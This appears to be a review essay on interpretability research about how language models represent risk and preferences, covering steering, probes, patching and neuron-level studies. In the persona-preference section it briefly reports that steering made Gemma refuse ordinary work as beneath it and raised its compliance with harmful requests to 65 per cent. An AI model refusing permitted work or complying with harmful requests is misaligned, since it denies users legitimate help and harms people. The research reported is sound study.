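*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) includes several of the missing tests. The researchers gave six models 100 dollars each to play a slot machine and let them bet or stop. A bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 per cent of the stake. In some games every bet was 10 dollars, and in others the model chose the amount. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose. The bankruptcy rate rose from 0 to 5.4 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.4 to 72.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers use "addiction-like" only for patterns of behaviour, such as raising bets after losses, and don't suggest that the models feel a craving.

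They searched the activations of these two models for information about the coming bet. They took the share of its money the model staked and removed the part that the balance and round number could predict. They then selected 200 sparse autoencoder features at layer 22 and fitted a ridge regression to predict the rest. In games left out of the fitting, the features explained between 7 and 27 per cent of the remaining variance, depending on the model and which of three betting games it played. For Gemma at the slot machine, the figure was 16.7 per cent.

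Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they also tested whether the activations improve predictions made from the written record of the game. For Gemma's slot-machine bets, a few variables from this record explained 14.0 per cent of the variance, and adding the sparse features raised this to 20.5 per cent. When added to a fuller record of 65 variables, the features explained another 4.4 percentage points on new games but only 0.2 on game situations the regression hadn't seen. The full hidden state added 5.9 points in both tests. Gemma's activations therefore contain some information about its next bet that these summaries of the game don't capture.

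To find out whether such information affects the bet, Lee and colleagues compared three directions:

- the direction built from bets, which is the average hidden state before unusually large bets minus the average before unusually small ones, given the balance and the round
- the readout direction, which is the sparse-feature regression converted back into a direction in the hidden state
- the balance direction, which tracks how much money the model has left

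They added each direction at six consecutive layers (16 to 21 in Gemma), in steps of 3 per cent of the hidden state's typical length. They also removed each direction from the hidden state. These are the results for Gemma:

| Direction | Change in share of balance bet, per step added | Standard deviations above random directions | Change in share after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from bets | +4.6 points | 4.4 | −3.7 points |
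| Readout | +0.8 points | 0.8 | −0.3 points |
| Balance | +0.7 points | 0.7 | +4.6 points |

Only the direction built from bets had the expected effect in both tests. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6 to 2.8 per cent of its balance, and Llama's from 21.1 to 15.9 per cent. In Llama, adding it at the highest strength also had a larger effect than adding random directions, though the researchers used only five random directions, compared with twenty for Gemma.

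This is better evidence than steering alone, because it suggests that the normal size of the bets depends partly on the direction. Oddly, though, removing only half of the hidden state's component along the direction lowered Gemma's average bet slightly more than removing all of it did, to 2.6 per cent. If bets rose steadily with this component, removing half should have had about half the effect. The researchers didn't test removing random directions, so part of the drop could come from altering the hidden state in any direction, although removing the readout direction did almost nothing.

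Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that predicts risk is different from the one that sets the bet, but this is too strong given a test in their appendix. When they fitted a ridge regression for the same target to the full hidden state instead of the sparse features, steering along the resulting direction did change Gemma's bets. Gemma bet 3.4 per cent of the balance when steered two steps down and 20.6 per cent when steered three steps up. They ran no random directions for this test, but the effect would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average for the random directions in the main experiment. A direction fitted to predict bets can therefore also change them. The sparse-feature direction may have failed to do so, much as in the Lasso example, because it kept features that predict the bet well and left out the parts of the hidden state that later layers use.

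A prompt that told Gemma to set its own target raised its average bet from 5.1 to 21.6 per cent of its balance. Patching the layer-22 activations from this prompt into runs without it gave bets of only 6.8 to 8.1 per cent. One possible reason is that the layers below 22 still process the original prompt while the model writes its reply. The study doesn't show that the prompt's effect passes through the direction built from bets.

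That direction also does not behave like a general appetite for risk. In one of the other games, the model picked between a safe exit and three losing gambles, and chose how much to invest. The direction for picking riskier gambles and the direction for investing more pointed away from each other, with a cosine similarity of −0.67. A direction that combined behaviour from all three games lowered Gemma's slot-machine bets but raised its preference for risky investments. The researchers added this combined direction, and one direction from each game, in all three games. Ten of these pairings of direction and game counted towards their test, including three in which a direction was added in its own game. Seven matched the predictions, but the researchers had decided in advance that a pass required eight. In Llama, the directions from the two games other than the slot machine shifted behaviour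 in their own games the opposite way to the prediction.

### Tests on other models

Researchers have since tested parts of the approach on other models. In a study of card and balloon gambles, Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine ways of building a direction. Their results help to explain why Zhu and colleagues' word direction had so little effect on choices. Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities had larger effects than random directions in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires, but in none of 40 tests on gambling. Directions built from a model's own choices always changed its gambling, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation of the random directions' effects. Some of these directions were just the difference between average activations for high and low bets. A strong effect therefore does not require a map of preferences, and a direction built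 from a list of words is easy to outperform.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether their directions merely made models name larger numbers, by removing twelve directions related to quantities, task wording and answer format. Directions built from choices kept 74 per cent of their effect on gambling, while those built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" kept 32 per cent.

Their results are harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the choice direction changed ratings of events, because directions built from choices barely affected answers about risky activities in the card and balloon study. Asking how risky an activity is differs from asking how likely one is to do it, which may explain some of the disagreement, but steering strength may explain more. When Kocielnik and colleagues increased the strength eightfold, even random directions disturbed the questionnaire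 answers five to nine times as much. Zhu and colleagues used large multipliers and didn't test random directions, so we can't tell how much of the change in ratings was specific to the choice direction.

Sparse features have also worked better elsewhere than in the slot-machine study. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50/50 gamble between a larger and a smaller prize. They found a feature related to attitudes towards risk, and setting it to a high value changed the model's choices. They chose this feature for its meaning, whereas Lee and colleagues combined 200 features that predicted bets, so the failure in the slot-machine study doesn't show that sparse features are useless for steering. Fan and colleagues also steered with a probe trained on examples of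 risk-taking. Both techniques often worked better than simple prompts, but the advantage shrank when the prompts included worked examples or asked for reasoning.

How well steering works also depends on the model. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tried to make models avoid risk when the stakes were astronomically high. Fine-tuning on examples raised the rate of safe choices from 2.45 to about 65 per cent. Steering worked fairly well on a Llama model but poorly on Qwen and on Gemma 3, a later version of the family that Zhu and colleagues steered.

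## Do choices between tasks depend on an internal representation of preference?

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied choices that have a consequence. The model reads two tasks, picks one and then has to do it, whereas a model that chooses between gambles never receives any money. They asked whether the model represents how favourable each task is to it in the current context. They call this an evaluative representation, as opposed to a descriptive one. For example, a person who represents an ice cream as good is evaluating it, while representing it as cold only describes it.

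The 6,000 tasks included real queries to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. For each of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, the researchers used the method of *Utility Engineering* to fit a utility to each task from the model's pairwise choices. They then showed the model one task at a time, recorded its hidden state at the end of the prompt, and fitted a ridge regression to predict the task's utility from that state. They call the direction of the regression weights the preference vector.

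They count the vector as evaluative if its score for a task predicts the model's choices, the score changes when the model's evaluation of the task changes, and adding the vector changes what the model chooses.

### Predicting choices

On tasks left out of the fitting, the score correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. Topic alone could produce a high correlation, because the utilities are much higher for some topics than for others. The researchers therefore left out whole topics, and the correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. They also fitted the same kind of regression to the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a vector summarising its content. Both models' hidden states predicted the utilities better than the encoder's output did, especially for topics left out of the fitting.

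The probe could still rely on descriptive features that many topics share, such as difficulty or harmfulness. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, describes a probe on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. This probe predicted the finished model's utilities with a correlation of 0.63. The base model presumably has no settled preferences between tasks, so the probe's predictive power probably comes at least partly from descriptive features.

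### Does the score follow the model's evaluation?

A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes how the model evaluates it. Gilg and colleagues did this with personas, characters that a prompt tells the model to play. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and supplied a compliant answer to each. At the end of these answers, Gemma's score was 4.52 points lower for the harmful version than for the harmless one. When the prompt told Gemma to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the score was 1.15 points higher for the harmful version.

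The text encoder processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt. Its harmful-minus-harmless difference shrank by about two thirds, from −3.23 to −1.01, but did not change sign. The encoder therefore captured some of the change from the text alone. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference moved towards zero without crossing it.

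Smaller changes to the prompt gave more consistent results. Sentences such as "You adore cheese" changed both the model's choices and the scores of tasks about cheese, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt expressed a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either love or hate a particular subject. Of 50 tasks, the one on that subject usually showed the largest change in score.

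| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, for topics left out of the fitting | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Edited biographies in which the right task ranked first | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Change in probability of choosing a task, from strong negative to strong positive steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

### Steering the choice

The last row of the table comes from a steering experiment, in which the researchers added the vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. With steering at layer 23 and a strength of 6 per cent of the hidden state's typical length, Gemma's probability of choosing a task was about 0.99 when the vector was added at that task's tokens and about 0.01 when it was subtracted. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The researchers tested each pair in both orders,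 so the vector can't simply have favoured the letter "A", as it might have in the gambling study.

The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, and they had already used some of the tasks to choose the layer. Neither is likely to matter much for an effect this large. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could stop the model from ever choosing it, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because the model already rated most harmless tasks highly.

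Steering depends heavily on the choice of layer, and it works between layers 17 and 26. In the earlier report, steering with a direction from layer 31, close to where prediction works best (layer 32), moved choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the model was undecided on the pairs used. Later layers are probably less effective because they collect information about both tasks at the end of the prompt, and a change to the task tokens has to come before this happens.

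In Qwen, the vector predicted choices better than in Gemma, but adding it hardly changed them. The researchers tried six layers, and at the best one, raising the strength up to fortyfold produced a change of at most 0.17. They used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, and other work has found that adding a single direction affects such models less. So Qwen may still have an evaluative representation, but the third condition has not been met for this model.

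### Do different personas share the vector?

Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for Gemma as the default Assistant and as six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross. If the Assistant's vector represented only the Assistant's preferences, it should predict another character's choices no better than the Assistant's utilities do. The Assistant's utilities correlate with Kross's at −0.146, but the vector's scores, read from Gemma's activations as Kross, correlate with Kross's utilities at 0.243. The vector did better than the Assistant's utilities for all six characters. Steering with the vector also worked on all six, moving the average probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

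The characters share the representation only partly. When the researchers fitted a vector to one character's choices and applied it while Gemma played another, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing, and at 0.67 with those of the character used to fit the vector. The correlation for Kross was −0.16 in the earlier report, so that result also depends on details of the method. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", whereas the current version states only that some preference information transfers.

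Transfer failed almost entirely when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which put the character in its weights and not just in the prompt. The original model's vector correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's vector correlated with the original model's utilities at 0.05. Each vector worked well on its own model, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure, because a vector from Llama-3.1-8B did transfer to eleven versions of that model fine-tuned to have different characters. The cause could be Qwen's larger size, its architecture or the extreme character. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit all its characters' preferences into the same few dimensions.

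### Preference or obedience?

When Gemma plays Kross and a harmful task scores highly, the vector may be tracking how well the task complies with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues give several arguments against this. They fitted the vector without any persona prompt. Steering also made Kross choose harmless tasks, whereas adding a compliance signal should have pushed him towards the harmful task wherever they added it. Steering worked almost as well when the persona prompt was in an earlier message. In the conflict between cheese and mathematics, the prompt didn't specify which should win, yet the score followed the model's choice.

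These arguments make simple obedience to the persona unlikely, but the vector could still mark a piece of text as the thing to do next. Gilg and colleagues accept that instruction following or the salience of a task could explain their results. Such a marker would make any character choose whichever task carried it. It would also fit the finding that adding the vector throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. It fits less well with other conversations under positive steering, in which Gemma turned down ordinary work as beneath it.

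Ratings could help to separate these explanations. If the vector encodes how good a task is, adding it at the task's tokens should raise the model's rating of the task even when the model isn't choosing between tasks. In the earlier report, steering at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect on ratings, although steering at the start of the model's reply raised them in two of three formats. That experiment used the direction that had steered choices only weakly, so repeating it at layer 23 would be more informative.

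### Where the choice is stored

Gilg and colleagues also used activation patching to find where Gemma stores its decision. They ran each pair of tasks in both orders and, at the marker that ends the user's message, copied the hidden state from one run to the other. Patching all layers reversed the choice in 56.9 per cent of cases. Patching single layers had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half the choices between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect again from layer 35. The decision therefore seems to be stored at this token in later layers than those where steering works, and the model has finished reading it by layer 35.

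In a smaller set of cases, the patch reversed 84 per cent of choices. The rate fell to 75 per cent when the researchers relabelled the tasks "1" and "2", and to 31 per cent when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. They conclude that the token stores both the position of the chosen task and its identity.

The evidence for position is stronger than the evidence for identity. Suppose Gemma prefers writing a poem to solving an equation, whichever comes first, so it names the first task in one run and the second in the other. Gemma would still choose the poem if the patch carried the poem's identity, but would switch to the equation if the patch carried the position. So when the model has a consistent preference between two tasks, a reversal means that it followed the position. The fall to 31 per cent shows that the patch depends on the content of the tasks, but not that it carries a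 preference for one of them.

The patch also replaced the whole hidden state, not just its component along the preference vector, so it can't show that the vector mediates the choice.

### Choosing without the vector

The researchers also removed the vector from Gemma's hidden states. The model still made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs, even when they removed the vector at layer 23, where adding it had the largest effect. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving agreement at 75 to 96 per cent.

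Gilg and colleagues think the computation is probably spread over enough directions that the model doesn't need this one. They also mention that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the hidden state to matter, but in that case removing a random direction shouldn't have changed up to a quarter of the choices. It's also possible that Gemma doesn't normally use the vector at all, and that adding large amounts of it affects a process that usually depends on something else. Removing a larger set of directions that predict preference would help decide between these explanations.

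Many directions in the activations predict task utilities. The researchers removed the vector from the recorded activations, fitted a new one to what was left, and repeated this several times. The later vectors were at right angles to the first and predicted the utilities of new tasks almost as well. Unlike the first, they failed on topics left out of the fitting. But the second vector predicted the preferences of different characters about as well as the first (median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58). Gilg and colleagues therefore claim that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one.

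### Pain, pleasure and points

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for an evaluation inside Gemma-2-9B, the model from the gambling study. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause it pain, and others that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. These prompts stated the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words.

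Without these additions, the model always chose 3. When 3 came with numbered pain, it never chose 3 in 498 valid answers, even when the pain was only 1 out of 10. It chose 2 in 98 per cent of trials when 2 came with numbered pleasure, but in less than 1 per cent when words such as "intense" described the pleasure. This looks more like a few rules triggered by wording than a trade-off between points and feelings.

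From the first layers on, a probe perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts. This is unsurprising, because one set contains the word "pain" and the other the word "pleasure", and the researchers tested the probe on the same prompts they fitted it to. A comparison classifier fitted to word counts scored an AUROC of only 0.741, even after the researchers reversed its answers. Since one word is enough to tell the sets apart, the low score suggests a fault in the baseline rather than information in the activations beyond the words.

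The causal tests found little evidence that the choice depends on such a representation. The researchers subtracted the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure and steered along the resulting direction at the last token. They measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3", which was 1.25 without steering. At layer 15, the largest positive dose raised this difference to 2.19 and the largest negative dose lowered it to −0.31. If we consider only those two answers, the probability of "2" rose from 78 to 90 per cent with the positive dose and fell to 42 per cent with the negative one. Small doses did almost nothing. At the same dose, a direction built from the output vectors of "2" and "3" moved the logit difference by about 50. At layer 13, the pain–pleasure direction had the opposite effect. Replacing the whole hidden state at layer 15 with the average for pain or for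 pleasure changed nothing, and removing the direction lowered the logit difference by 0.125.

Steering was most effective on the output of the attention block at layer 14, where it changed the logit difference by about 2 in either direction. The researchers then replaced the output of individual heads with its average for pain or for pleasure. The results of the two replacements differed by 0.063 for each of two heads, and by 0.188 for all 16 heads together. The researchers infer that the effect is spread over several heads. However, all the logit differences in this test are multiples of 0.0625, so the single-head effects could be due to rounding.

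It also isn't clear which choice the direction should favour. Pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 are both reasons to choose 2, so making the state more pleasant should favour 2 in the pleasure prompts but weaken the reason to avoid 3 in the pain prompts. The study covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so later layers may show a clearer signal.

### One intervention, two correlations

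When Bianco and Shiller steered one of these heads, the dose correlated at 0.877 with one measure of choosing "2" and at −0.228 with another. The first measure counts only the two digits and takes the share that goes to "2". The second is the probability of "2" among all the tokens the model could write. Invented numbers show how they can move in opposite directions:

| | "2" | "3" | All other tokens | Share of "2" among the two digits |
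|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| After steering | 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% |

Here steering makes "2" less likely, but it reduces "3" even more and shifts probability to other tokens, so the first measure goes up and the second goes down. The researchers prefer the first because it isolates the decision they are studying. That is reasonable for comparing the two options, but the increase does not simply mean a stronger preference for "2", because the model also becomes more likely to write something else. Neither correlation shows the size of the effect, which was only about 0.005 logits per unit of dose.

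### One axis for "good" and "true"

Gilg and colleagues' vector also separated true statements from false ones, although they had fitted it only to choices between tasks. The average scores of true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This fits the proposal in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) that models judge what is good and what is true along a single direction, the valence–assent axis.

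They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and applied principal component analysis to the hidden states at the last token. At layer 28, the first principal component accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's answers. Steering along this component also shifted the model's judgements of whether news headlines were positive, and changed its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Steering had similar effects on values and headlines in all eight models they tested.

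To compare this axis with one for truth, they asked the model whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right. They extracted the main component in the same way and scored the same activations along both axes. The scores correlated at 0.995, but the axes were much less alike, with a correlation of 0.64 between their entries. Across the eight models, the correlation between entries ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth, and from 0.33 to 0.68 for an axis based on the pleasantness of words.

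As in the Lasso example for gambles, different directions can give almost identical scores if the activations vary mostly along one line. The correlation of 0.995 therefore doesn't show that the model uses one direction for both judgements. The steering results are better evidence that the judgements share something.

The axis and Gilg and colleagues' vector may both reflect agreement rather than value. In the smallest model, the axis predicted the model's own answers about letter order almost perfectly, but predicted the correct answers much less well. Steering against the truth also changed the model's reasoning. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". A signal to agree would explain these results, and it could also make a model accept a task. If Gilg and colleagues' vector is partly such a signal, it would separate true from false statements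 and steer choices without encoding how much the model likes a task.

### Directions that change during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning over a conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues could steer. They fitted a direction that separates true from false answers to yes–no questions. In some of the examples, the user declares an "opposite day" and the model has to give wrong answers, so the direction couldn't simply follow whatever answer the model was about to give.

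They then replayed a conversation in which a model gradually makes mystical claims about chakras and calls itself a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while true answers to general science questions still scored higher than false ones. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, but it still got 95 per cent of the general questions right. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores changed depending on which side Gemma was playing. Science fiction stories had much less effect, which suggests that the role Gemma plays matters more than the content.

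In such a reversal, the direction may keep one meaning, such as "what my current character would affirm", while the statements move along it, or the direction itself may come to mean something else. Probe scores change in the same way in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

Steering can help show whether a direction has the same effect in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction, at the token just before the answer, that pushed Gemma towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. It pushed Gemma towards "no" after the conversation about chakras, but towards "yes" again after a conversation about consciousness. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, by contrast, pushed choices the same way for every character they tried. They used short persona prompts, not long conversations, so it is unknown whether their vector would keep its effect after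 the conversation about chakras.

### Can one fixed direction be a preference?

A fixed direction can at most be a scale on which the model places the options. It can't contain the model's preferences, because the same vector is associated with liking mathematics in one character and disliking it in another. The rest of the computation, which depends on the weights and the prompt, makes the model place a poem above an equation. If a model uses such a scale, the utilities fitted to its choices correspond to positions along the direction, but only for the character it is currently playing.

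Even then, a direction can exist in a network long before it affects choices. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a vector from passages describing pleasant and unpleasant states of mind. A model wrote short passages about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers had the model reread this text, adding the vector only while it read about one of the places. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which place it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition, so only the stored activations from the earlier tokens could affect the choice. In five of seven models, adding more of the pleasant vector made the model more likely to choose the steered place.

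The effect seems to depend on the place rather than on the model's own experience of it. When the passages described a visit by a woman called Maya, steering changed the model's choice just as much. Steering also changed the model's prediction of which place someone who had visited neither would choose.

Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on OLMo-2-32B at several stages of its training. The vectors from the different stages were nearly identical, but their effect on choice was small in the base model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour responses that raters preferred. Training therefore changed how the model's later computation used the vectors.

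Gemma-3-27B, one of the two exceptions, tended to avoid whichever place the researchers had steered, whether the vector was pleasant or unpleasant. In the same model, a vector fitted to choices between tasks controlled those choices almost completely. A direction for pleasant states therefore cannot reliably replace one fitted to choices, even if both predict what a model calls good.

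## Should behaviour be tied to neurons, directions, sparse features or verbal descriptions?

Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations that controlled its choices between tasks when they added it. Removing the direction barely changed those choices, so it leaves much about them unexplained. Researchers can also describe activations using neurons, sparse features or sentences written by another language model.

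Neurons seem the natural place to start, because they are part of the network, whereas researchers have to fit a direction or a sparse feature. Each neuron in an MLP block has an activation, which depends on the hidden state, and an output vector, which is the same for every prompt. The block multiplies the two and adds the result to the residual stream, so a neuron defines both a direction and when to add it.

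### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Behaviour is hard to tie to single neurons because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated inputs, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

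Suppose a network has two neurons for three features: French text, questions and cats. It could represent them as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), three directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. For a French statement, this gives 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, so a layer that ignores negative values reads all three correctly. For a French question, the French and question directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the layer reads only 0.5 for each. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. It also makes neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron here responds to all three features.

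A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features by writing each hidden state as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

with far more directions d than h has dimensions. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients f, so that most of them are zero for any one input. This assumes that features add together, that few are present at once, and that a larger coefficient means more of the same thing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training doesn't reward directions for being interpretable.

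The assumption about coefficients can fail. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Ordinary directions may be more consistent, since Hewitt trained this vector to switch tasks. But the result shows that increasing the strength can change what an intervention does, which is another reason to be cautious about the large multipliers in the gambling study.

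Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In a layer with two neurons, features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are orthogonal, yet each neuron responds to both.

### The case for returning to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the improved model had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

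Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses seem to develop by extension, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata describes the audits behind these percentages as preliminary and says that they depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

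The case doesn't depend only on these audits. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in three ways:

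- **Sparsity.** The researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every run. The model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent.
- **Number of roles.** They traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
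- **Descriptions.** AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

The last test is fairly easy because it uses random text. The description "Colorado" would pass it even if the neuron responded to only some mentions of the state. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. The predicted values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair.

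*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It used the Jacobian lens to translate each neuron's output vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", the name shared by the tool, John the Ripper, and the evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention the name.

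Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The model uses many neurons to recall a fact, and researchers usually have to change many of them before it gets the fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret how the model recalls it.

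### What the neuron studies leave open

Goodfire's sparsity result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is far too many to read one by one.

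Goodfire also left out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens among its experts before their neurons process them, so if an expert receives mostly numbers, its neurons will appear to be selective for numbers. In two such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this sorting, but inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked the model that Goodfire used.

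Results may also depend on the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection and notes that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. A neuron with one role in ordinary web text may have another in a long conversation with an unusual character.

The 1 per cent figure depends on the Jacobian lens, which shows only concepts that have a single token. If a neuron adds "John" and also something the lens can't show, it would appear to add only one concept. The lens is also noisy, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that reduces the noise by fitting separate matrices to different clusters of activations.

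The main results of these studies concern words, topics and facts. A model choosing between two tasks has to compare them even if they have no topic in common, and we can learn little about how it does that from a neuron that reliably adds "John".

### What neurons could add to a preference direction

Neurons could still help to explain a direction that researchers have already found. Because the residual stream is a sum, so is a task's score along the preference vector v. Leaving out rescaling, it equals

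v·h = v·h₀ + Σ aᵢ(v·wᵢ) + the contributions of the attention heads

where h₀ is the starting vector, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its output vector. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and v·w = 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score.

Researchers could take one task that Gemma likes and one it dislikes and list the neurons that contribute most to the difference in score. If these neurons respond to violence or to difficult mathematics whatever character Gemma is playing, the vector mostly combines descriptions of the task. If they respond to whatever the current character enjoys, the vector is more likely to be evaluative. They might also respond to instructions or to true statements, in which case the vector could be a signal to comply or agree.

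This could also explain why removing the vector had so little effect. A neuron's output vector is rarely parallel to v, so the neuron also changes the residual stream in other directions. Removing v leaves those changes in place, and later layers may be able to compute the choice from them. Switching off the neurons would better test whether the choice depends on them, because it would remove everything they add. As a control, researchers would need to switch off equally active neurons that don't write to v.

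The list of neurons could be long, since the Gemma 3 model that needs 286,000 neurons per token is the same size as the one Gilg and colleagues steered. A single choice may depend on far fewer, but the results on facts suggest that it will seldom depend on just one or two. Neurons are also unlikely to predict choices better than the fitted direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

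### Neurons for personality traits

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, linked a questionnaire directly to neurons. They used the BFI-2, which measures five broad personality traits with 12 statements each. The models had to name the trait, such as extraversion, that each statement describes.

To select neurons for each trait, the researchers ranked the 60 statements by how strongly they activated each neuron. They scored the ranking for extraversion by average precision, which is 1 if all 12 extraversion statements come first and lower if other statements are mixed in. They scored it for the other four traits in the same way. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each trait were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

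They then intervened on the top 30 per cent of neurons for a trait. While the model read a statement about one trait, they set the neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their normal activations and those for a suppressed trait to the 1st. For some traits, a linear probe's prediction switched to the target trait in more than 80 per cent of cases. The model's own written label was harder to control. Shifts towards the target reached only about 50 per cent, varied more between traits, and often came with shifts towards a third trait.

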